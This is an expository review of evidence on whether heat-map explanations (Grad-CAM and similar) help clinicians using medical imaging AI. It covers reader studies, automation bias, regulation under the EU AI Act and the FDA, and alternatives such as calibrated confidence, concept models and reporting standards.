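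Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details made the radiologists less likely to rely on the wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn the maps by hand, so faults in Grad-CAM or other methods can't explain the result. This suggests that fixing those faults might not be enough to stop doctors from relying on wrong suggestions, although the experiment didn't test how they would react to the odd patterns that real methods sometimes produce.

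### How often the AI is right

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, studied a different task, recognising genetic syndromes from photographs of children's faces. They randomly assigned 31 medical geneticists to see either the AI's probabilities alone or the probabilities with a saliency map and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. The AI had misclassified six of the 18 photographs. Each geneticist answered before and after seeing the AI's output.

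| Change after seeing the AI's output | AI only | AI and map |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong AI answers harmed the geneticists' diagnoses by almost the same amount with and without the map. When the AI was wrong, the geneticists' confidence, which they rated on a five-point scale, fell further with the map. The map may have made them warier, but this didn't lead to better diagnoses. With only 13 people in the map group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

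These figures also show why a study's overall result depends on its mix of cases. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the cases, and its help raises accuracy by $g$ on those and lowers it by $h$ on the others, the overall change is

$$\Delta = a\,g - (1 - a)\,h$$

For the group without maps, $g$ is 0.190 and $h$ is 0.213. The AI was right on two-thirds of the photographs, so the overall gain is only 5.6 percentage points. If the AI were right on 95% of cases and the geneticists reacted the same way, the gain would be 17 points. If it were right on half, they would do slightly worse than without it. A developer could make the same tool look excellent or useless by choosing the test cases, so a study should report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

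*Care to Explain?* (2024), by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, compared two kinds of AI explanation for chest X-rays in a study of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Local explanations mark the important part of the patient's own X-ray, while global explanations show similar X-rays from earlier cases. When the AI's advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

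Local explanations also made physicians accept or reject the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. That would save time with a reliable model, but it leaves less time to notice a mistake. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether adding a marked region is better than giving the AI's answer alone.

### Seeing the map before the answer

In most studies, doctors see the AI's answer before the heat map or together with it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 40 radiographers and 54 students to judge arm and hand X-rays first without AI feedback, then with a Grad-CAM map, and finally with the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence. This order tests how well people can use a map before they know the verdict it is supposed to explain.

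| Average accuracy | Alone | After the map | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Fracture or other abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

Even when the AI was right, the map didn't help, while the AI's verdict raised accuracy by 13 points. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, the map made people significantly less accurate, by between four and eight points depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures one uses. The students' accuracy fell most on these X-rays, from 63.3% to 50.7%. They also said more often than the radiographers that the map had changed their minds.

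The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and more than 40% of the participants used a mobile phone, on which a fine fracture would be hard to see. After seeing the map, participants answered image by image, but the verdict covered a whole examination, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how radiographers would do at a hospital workstation, but they do show that a map without a verdict can lead people, especially beginners, away from a correct diagnosis.

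In both groups, participants' average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study. Evidently, people can grow more sceptical of a system in general and still follow its advice on a particular image.

### Where doctors look

A heat map can help clinicians reject a wrong answer only if they look at it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 intensive care physicians prescribing treatment in a simulated ward. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. But they didn't look longer at the explanations beside the unsafe recommendations than at those beside the safe ones.

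The physicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was were also unrelated to how long they looked at it. They were choosing drug and fluid doses, not reading scans, and a radiologist might pay more attention to a colour overlay on an image they already have to examine. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of studies that only ask doctors whether they like heat maps.

### From 96.7% to 99.9%

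Some reader studies report large benefits. One of the most striking is *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), in which three radiologists looked for cancer in 912 CT images. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM to 99.9% with it, a drop from about 30 mistakes per 912 images to about one. They also read about 25% faster with Grad-CAM.

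The radiologists read each image first without the map and then with it. People often notice something new on a second look and usually finish faster, so accuracy and speed could both have improved without the map. To measure this effect, the researchers could have asked another group to read the images twice with no map, or shown the map first for a random half of the images.

The study also had no condition in which radiologists saw the AI's answer without a heat map. If the maps of cancerous and healthy images looked different, the radiologists could have worked out the model's answer from the map and copied it. The model classified 905 of its 912 test images correctly, so copying it would have given them an accuracy of 99.2%. Because the model made only seven errors, the study provides very little evidence about whether the maps helped anyone catch a mistake.

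The 912 images appear to be cross-sections from just 24 patients, about 38 each. A radiologist who spots a tumour in one cross-section knows to expect it in the next, so these images provide less evidence than 912 independent images would.

*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) provides more useful evidence because it tested a commercial product on difficult X-rays. The patients were lying down, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see, and CT scans showed who had one. Three residents and three specialists in intensive care read each X-ray without the software's heat map and then immediately again with it.

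| | Alone | With the software | Software by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents: collapsed lungs detected | 46.8% | 57.3% | 61.0% |
| Specialists: collapsed lungs detected | 65.6% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Residents: healthy sides correctly cleared | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.3% |
| Specialists: healthy sides correctly cleared | 90.9% | 95.6% | 94.3% |

Residents detected significantly more collapses, and specialists correctly cleared significantly more healthy sides. For large collapses, which are the most likely to need a chest drain, the residents' detection rate rose from 71.4% to 88.9%. An improvement of this size could matter to patients, even if some of it came from the second look.

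In this product, though, the heat map is the AI's answer. The software shows a map only when it detects an abnormality, and it doesn't name the abnormality, so a doctor can't see the answer without the map. The study therefore supports using the software to alert doctors to abnormalities, but it doesn't show that explaining an alert helps them further.

Showing the location might still make an alarm easier to check. Skin folds caused ten of the software's 19 false alarms, and an experienced doctor may recognise a fold once they know where to look. To test this, researchers could compare the heat map with a plain message such as "possible abnormality" on the same X-rays.

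### A heat map in the emergency department

Reader studies take place in quiet conditions, with no patient waiting. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when two San Diego hospitals gave emergency physicians a heat map during the first wave of the pandemic. The software took about four minutes to process a chest X-ray, and physicians could open the result in their usual image viewer.

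The researchers collected 202 short surveys from 45 physicians, each about one X-ray. In 41 of them (20%), the physician said that the map had contributed to a decision. These physicians could choose more than one kind of decision:

| Decision that the map contributed to | Surveys |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 12 |
| Further tests | 11 |
| Time spent in the emergency department | 11 |
| Final diagnosis | 6 |
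| Whether to admit the patient | 4 |
| Other | 9 |

The map therefore contributed to the final diagnosis in about 3% of all surveys, by the physicians' own account. Several physicians also said it had prompted them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive, for patients who might otherwise have gone undiagnosed. These anecdotes are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the decisions the map influenced were better. Physicians could decline the survey, so those who answered may have been unusually keen on the software or unusually critical of it.

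This map also differed from a Grad-CAM overlay in that its colours showed the model's prediction, whereas Grad-CAM's colours are meant to explain a prediction. The developers had trained the network on X-rays with marked areas of disease, and it gave every pixel a probability of pneumonia. The deployment therefore shows that some busy physicians will use a coloured overlay, but not whether they benefit from an explanation.

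### Fifty-one studies

The review by Ud Din and colleagues, published in May 2026, gives the broadest overview of how clinicians respond to explanations of imaging models. For each outcome, the review counts how many studies measured it directly and how many reported a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 1 |
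| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Safety, including automation bias | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The remaining studies found mixed results or no effect. The table covers every kind of explanation, but most of the studies used heat maps or other attribution methods. Clinicians usually like explanations and say they trust a model more when it provides them. Greater trust helps only if the model is reliable, and only six studies directly tested what happens when it isn't.

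Of the two studies with positive safety results, one showed doctors similar cases and the other gave them arguments for and against a diagnosis. Neither result came from a standard heat map. Other studies had negative results. In one, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time even on cases where its classification was deliberately wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the researchers added detail to the explanation, including maps of the tumour's location.

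Some of the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions reflect the effect of the AI's answer rather than the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, although they acknowledge elsewhere in the review that the map itself added nothing significant. Quoting the figure of 23 out of 34 as evidence for heat maps would therefore confuse the two effects, which the middle condition is meant to prevent.

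The reviewers judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias. That rating is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends partly on the number of participants, with cut-offs the reviewers call somewhat arbitrary, and a study can receive it without a comparison group. The reviewers report that physicians in the San Diego deployment, one of the eight, saw Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. But the maps were not Grad-CAM, and the physicians credited them with a part in the final diagnosis six times.

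The review also lists the study of genetic syndromes among the eight and reports high satisfaction with its saliency maps, but Sümer and colleagues say the geneticists were sceptical of them. The largest of the eight, with 118 participants, tested people who weren't medical experts. The individual studies are safer to rely on than the review's totals.

The reviewers searched for papers that mentioned surveys or questionnaires, which favours studies of opinion over studies of accuracy and may also have skewed the review's findings. Their 51 studies don't include the experiments by Jabbour, Sayres or Prinster and their colleagues, all of which measured accuracy. The reviewers also used an AI model to help screen papers and extract data, though people checked the included studies. The studies were too different for a meta-analysis, so the review can't estimate the average effect of a heat map.

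Still, the better-controlled studies in the review mostly agree with the experiments it missed. In a study of 16 orthopaedists, adding coloured saliency maps to the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses. But in a trial at three centres, doctors graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with an AI that displayed Grad-CAM maps in real time, and in a few small studies accuracy also rose after doctors saw an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured whether patients fared better, and none that followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learn when to ignore a map.

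## Should heat maps be required for clinical AI, and what could replace them?

Requiring hospitals to show heat maps would be hard to justify, since the maps added little to the AI's answer in most controlled experiments. Researchers mostly debate a broader requirement, that clinical AI should be able to explain its answers. Heat maps are part of this debate because developers can easily add them to a finished network.

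### Explain it or test it?

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against relying on explanations. They accepted that explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general, but not that they can justify its answer for one patient. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), the argument is that doctors often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. The alternative is to test the model thoroughly on many different groups of patients and trust it only as far as the results justify.

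DeGrave and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They call explainable AI "a prerequisite to clinical deployment" because an external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital.

These positions are closer than they sound. DeGrave's team used explanations to investigate models rather than to reassure a doctor about a patient, and Ghassemi supports using them to investigate models. According to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on one of Ghassemi's talks, explanations can and should help people audit AI systems and catch their flaws and biases.

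A trial that compares doctors with and without a model would also answer part of DeGrave's objection. A COVID-19 model that relies on the patient's sex, for example, might beat chance in an external test but would give doctors no new information, so the trial would probably show no benefit. The trial wouldn't show why, though, and a model that passed could still fail later if its success depended on something that changes, such as the hospital's X-ray machines.

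Other critics point out that medicine already uses some drugs that nobody can fully explain, because trials show they work. Cinà and colleagues reply that radiography machines are a better comparison, because only specialists may operate them and those specialists need to understand how they fail. They add that trials are slow and expensive, so explanations could save time by exposing implausible models before a trial.

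Cinà and colleagues' reply about individual patients is weaker for images than for health records. If a model that reads health records bases a prediction on a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether these are good reasons. But Cinà and colleagues agree that a single pixel means nothing by itself. When a map highlights a kidney, the doctor recognises a kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place. Their paper therefore defends explainable AI in general much better than heat maps. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) also defends explanations calculated after training, as useful but no "silver bullet".

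### Models that people can understand directly

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacing opaque models rather than explaining them. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, which would make the model unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model used to explain a network agrees with it on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the network on the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

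This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. It is weaker against CAM and HiResCAM, which can account exactly for the score of some networks because they describe only the last step of the calculation. Rudin's second objection still applies to them, because a map shows where the relevant information is but not what the network does with it. In Rudin's example, the maps of one photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, and papers that print only the map for the correct class hide this problem. Babic and colleagues, whose article HealthExec summarises in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression that we understand the model better.

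Rudin also denies that understandable models have to be less accurate. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences are about as accurate. Unlike the facts in a court record, the tens of thousands of brightness values in an X-ray mean little individually. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but says that developers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy.

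Models with interpretability built in could replace heat maps. One example is AsymMirai, which approximates Mirai, a more complex model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from mammograms. AsymMirai does this by measuring local differences between the left and right breasts, which a radiologist can inspect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, six of which used models with interpretability built in. None of the 14 tested whether the explanations helped people read mammograms, so the benefit to doctors is still unproven.

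Interpretable models can learn shortcuts too. A model that compares X-rays with typical examples might learn a marker letter as its typical example of COVID-19, although a developer would have a good chance of noticing. Rudin claims that researchers would have noticed a pneumonia network relying on the printed word "portable" if they had used an interpretable model, or even a black box with explanations. That is plausible for a printed word, but heat maps failed to reveal a blurred background in experiments with planted shortcuts.

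Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would require the developer of an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Suppose an opaque model detects 90% of collapsed lungs and an interpretable one detects 88%, with the same number of false alarms. The first rule would allow the opaque model because it performs better. Under the second, the hospital could compare the two figures and decide whether detecting two more collapsed lungs in every hundred is worth using a model it can't interpret. The second rule seems more practical for imaging, because two models will rarely perform equally well, and it would also make developers try interpretable alternatives.

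### What the law requires

Neither US nor EU rules for medical AI require a heat map. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a legal exemption for some decision-support software doesn't cover image analysis, so a developer can't avoid FDA oversight by adding an explanation.

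The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021, and further principles on transparency in June 2024. Under these, developers should describe a product's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and, where appropriate, how the model works. The principles are not binding, but they increasingly shape what developers submit to regulators. A coloured overlay in a commercial product may be the AI's answer rather than an explanation of it, as in the collapsed-lung software that Nakamura and colleagues tested.

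The EU's AI Act classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The deployer would usually be a hospital. An unofficial guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help developers comply. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Its fourth paragraph covers awareness of automation bias, freedom to override the output, and the ability to interpret it correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

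A heat map could be one of these tools, but the words "for example" allow others. A developer who adds a heat map must still address automation bias, and the reader studies give little reason to expect the map to reduce it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit assessment. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* concludes that patients therefore have no right under this article to an explanation of a medical device's output, and that EU data-protection law doesn't create a general right to a technical explanation either. Even where Article 86 applies, the explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which a heat map alone would not do.

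The Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices.

For imaging devices, these texts require transparency and human oversight, so Ud Din and colleagues overstate the requirements when they write that regulators increasingly mandate explainability as a safety mechanism. But they are right that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that any explanation makes AI safer. Cinà and colleagues propose that regulators allow explanations without prescribing a technique, and ask developers to justify the one they choose. This would be a useful rule for heat maps, because a developer would have to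 say what the map is for.

### Locating a lesion

A network trained on images in which experts have marked the disease is the obvious choice for showing where disease is. Such networks located collapsed lungs and pneumonia better than any of the heat maps that Arun and colleagues tested. General-purpose heat maps also do poorly on mammograms. In a benchmark that Pesapane and colleagues describe, the map's peak fell on the lesion 41% of the time with Grad-CAM, 35% with Eigen-CAM and 30% with Grad-CAM++.

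The main drawback is that an expert has to outline or box the disease on many training images. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, give this as a reason to derive tumour outlines from heat maps instead. They acknowledge that a dedicated segmentation network might be more accurate. However, they trained their classifiers on 4,834 brain images with tumour outlines, so their method didn't avoid the work of outlining. A hospital with that many outlines could train a network to find tumours directly.

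For some predictions, there is no lesion to locate. Pesapane and colleagues describe a study of a breast cancer risk model whose maps resembled those of a lesion detector for cancers up to about a year away. For cancers more than three years away, the maps reflected general features of the breast, such as density, which a box around one spot would summarize poorly.

### Flagging a doubtful answer

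A hospital can start with the model's confidence to warn doctors about possible errors. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, confidence was a better guide to errors than the position of the heat map. Confidence is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability of pneumonia and only 60 have it, the model is overconfident.

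A single probability also doesn't show how much it depends on the details of training. A deep ensemble, which is a group of separately trained networks, can show this. Suppose five networks give one patient probabilities of 88%, 89%, 90%, 91% and 92%, and another patient 55%, 98%, 99%, 99% and 99%. Both averages are 90%, but the disagreement about the second patient is a reason to ask for another opinion. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, runs one network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary.

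Agreement among networks doesn't guarantee that their answer is right. Five networks trained on the same COVID-19 images could all rely on the same marker letters and agree almost perfectly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also warns that a system can't check whether its uncertainty estimates are still reliable in an unfamiliar setting.

Hospitals therefore need to check the threshold at which the model raises an alarm, using their own labelled cases. Even a small sample would have revealed that DenseNet was missing nearly all the oedema cases at Stanford. Smaller problems take more cases to detect, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If a model finds 40 of 50 known cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. Lowering the threshold would catch more disease but also cause more false alarms, so the hospital should measure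 both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

### Finding a shortcut

External tests and edited images are the most direct ways to look for shortcuts, as the COVID-19 studies showed. But an external test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, and researchers have to think of a feature before they can test it by editing images. Heat maps can help by suggesting features to edit.

DeGrave and colleagues expected their generative networks to capture a wider range of differences between the two groups of images than saliency maps would, because training pushed the networks to find every feature that separated the groups. Researchers still have to test each feature the networks suggest separately.

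Preventing shortcuts is better than finding them later. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that datasets include details of the patients, hospitals and image processing, so that specialists can predict likely shortcuts. They also suggest training models to measure how much visible evidence of COVID-19 an X-ray contains, instead of only predicting whether the patient has it. Identifying the hospital would then do less to improve a network's predictions, provided that the amount of visible disease varied within each hospital.

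### Explaining a finding

Most alternatives to heat maps try to show why a model gave an image its label. A counterfactual image is a version of the original, altered so that the model would label it differently. For a mammogram labelled high-risk, it might show the same breast with a smaller, smoother lesion. Another alternative is to show similar past images with known diagnoses. A prototype network calculates its label from how closely parts of the new image resemble typical examples it learned in training.

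Concept-based models use terms that doctors already know. In one type, the concept bottleneck, the network first scores concepts and then combines them into a diagnosis. Suppose its score for a lung nodule being malignant is

$$s = 3c_1 + c_2 - 2$$

where $c_1$ is its estimate that the nodule has a spiky edge and $c_2$ its estimate that the nodule is large. With $c_1 = 0.9$ and $c_2 = 1$, the score is 1.7 and the probability 85%. If a radiologist sees that the edge is smooth and sets $c_1$ to 0, the score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. The doctor can correct a specific mistake, which a heat map doesn't allow. But the formula doesn't show how the network recognised a spiky edge, and a shortcut could affect that step.

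TCAV can test whether an existing network's predictions are sensitive to a concept, such as spiky edges. It uses examples with and without the concept to find the direction in the network's internal features that separates them. It then measures the share of images in a class whose score for that class rises when their features move in that direction. The result describes the model's general behaviour, and only for concepts that someone has thought to test.

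Ud Din and colleagues consider these approaches more promising than heat maps. The table shows the main studies behind that view.

| Explanation | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 118 non-experts | Better understanding, trust and satisfaction than with two kinds of heat map |
| Similar cases | 16 clinicians | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| Arguments for and against a diagnosis | 10 clinicians | More accurate, with better-placed trust, than with a single prediction |
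| Concept scores and prototypes | 6 clinicians | Confidence rose for both right and wrong predictions |
| Concepts in pregnancy ultrasound | 46 clinicians | Judged useful in about three-quarters of cases |
| Interactive concepts in prostate MRI | 7 radiologists | Better understanding, trust and scoring of lesions |

The evidence for replacing heat maps with any of these is still weak. The largest study didn't involve doctors, and the benefits it reported were in how people understood and felt about the explanations. The gain from similar cases was only 2.1 percentage points. In Prinster and colleagues' larger study, similar X-rays protected physicians from wrong AI advice barely better than marked regions did.

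The prostate studies offer a more direct comparison. Ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly for finding lesions, while seven others did well with interactive concepts. But the studies had different designs, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole difference. Presenting both sides of a diagnosis deserves a larger trial because it gives doctors a reason to consider that the AI may be wrong.

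### Explanations in words

Language models can now describe a scan and give reasons for a diagnosis. Written reasons can describe features that a heat map can't, such as the texture of a lesion, and doctors can check them against the image. But these reasons may sound plausible and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends judging written reasons separately on clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image and faithfulness to the prediction process.

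Nguezet and colleagues' system turns a Grad-CAM-type map into a tumour outline, uses an atlas to identify the brain structures under the outline, and gives this information to a language model, which writes a report. If the heat map is in the wrong place, the report could be fluent and confident but name the wrong part of the brain. According to the abstract, the study compared the language models by readability, coherence and variety of vocabulary, none of which would reveal such an error.

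### What to report with a heat map

No universally accepted standard exists for judging explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology, of which 179 included an explanation method and only one formally measured the explanation's quality. Pesapane and colleagues sort their 14 mammography studies by the strongest evidence each provides:

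| Evidence about the explanation | Studies |
|---|---|
| It looks plausible | 5 |
| Measured on the study's own data | 7 |
| Tested on outside data | 2 |
| Tested for its effect on readers or clinical work | 0 |

They recommend that researchers state in advance what an explanation is supposed to show, choose a measure that fits the claim, test it on different data, and find out whether it improves decisions. Combined with the problems found in earlier experiments, this suggests six things that a paper or product should report if it shows a heat map:

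- What the map is meant to show, such as the location of a lesion or the evidence the model used.
- How the software made it, including the method, the network layer or baseline, the output it explains and the colour scale.
- Maps from a random sample of patients, including false alarms and missed cases, with maps for other possible diagnoses of the same image.
- A score that matches the claim, next to a simple reference. For location, this could be a fixed picture of where the disease usually occurs. For faithfulness, it could be the effect of removing random regions.
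- The same score at a hospital that supplied no training data, reported separately from the model's accuracy there. In one mammography study, the maps still highlighted relevant parts of lesions at outside hospitals even though accuracy on some tasks had fallen.
- If the developer says that the map helps doctors, their results with the AI's answer alone and with the map added, broken down by whether the AI was right.
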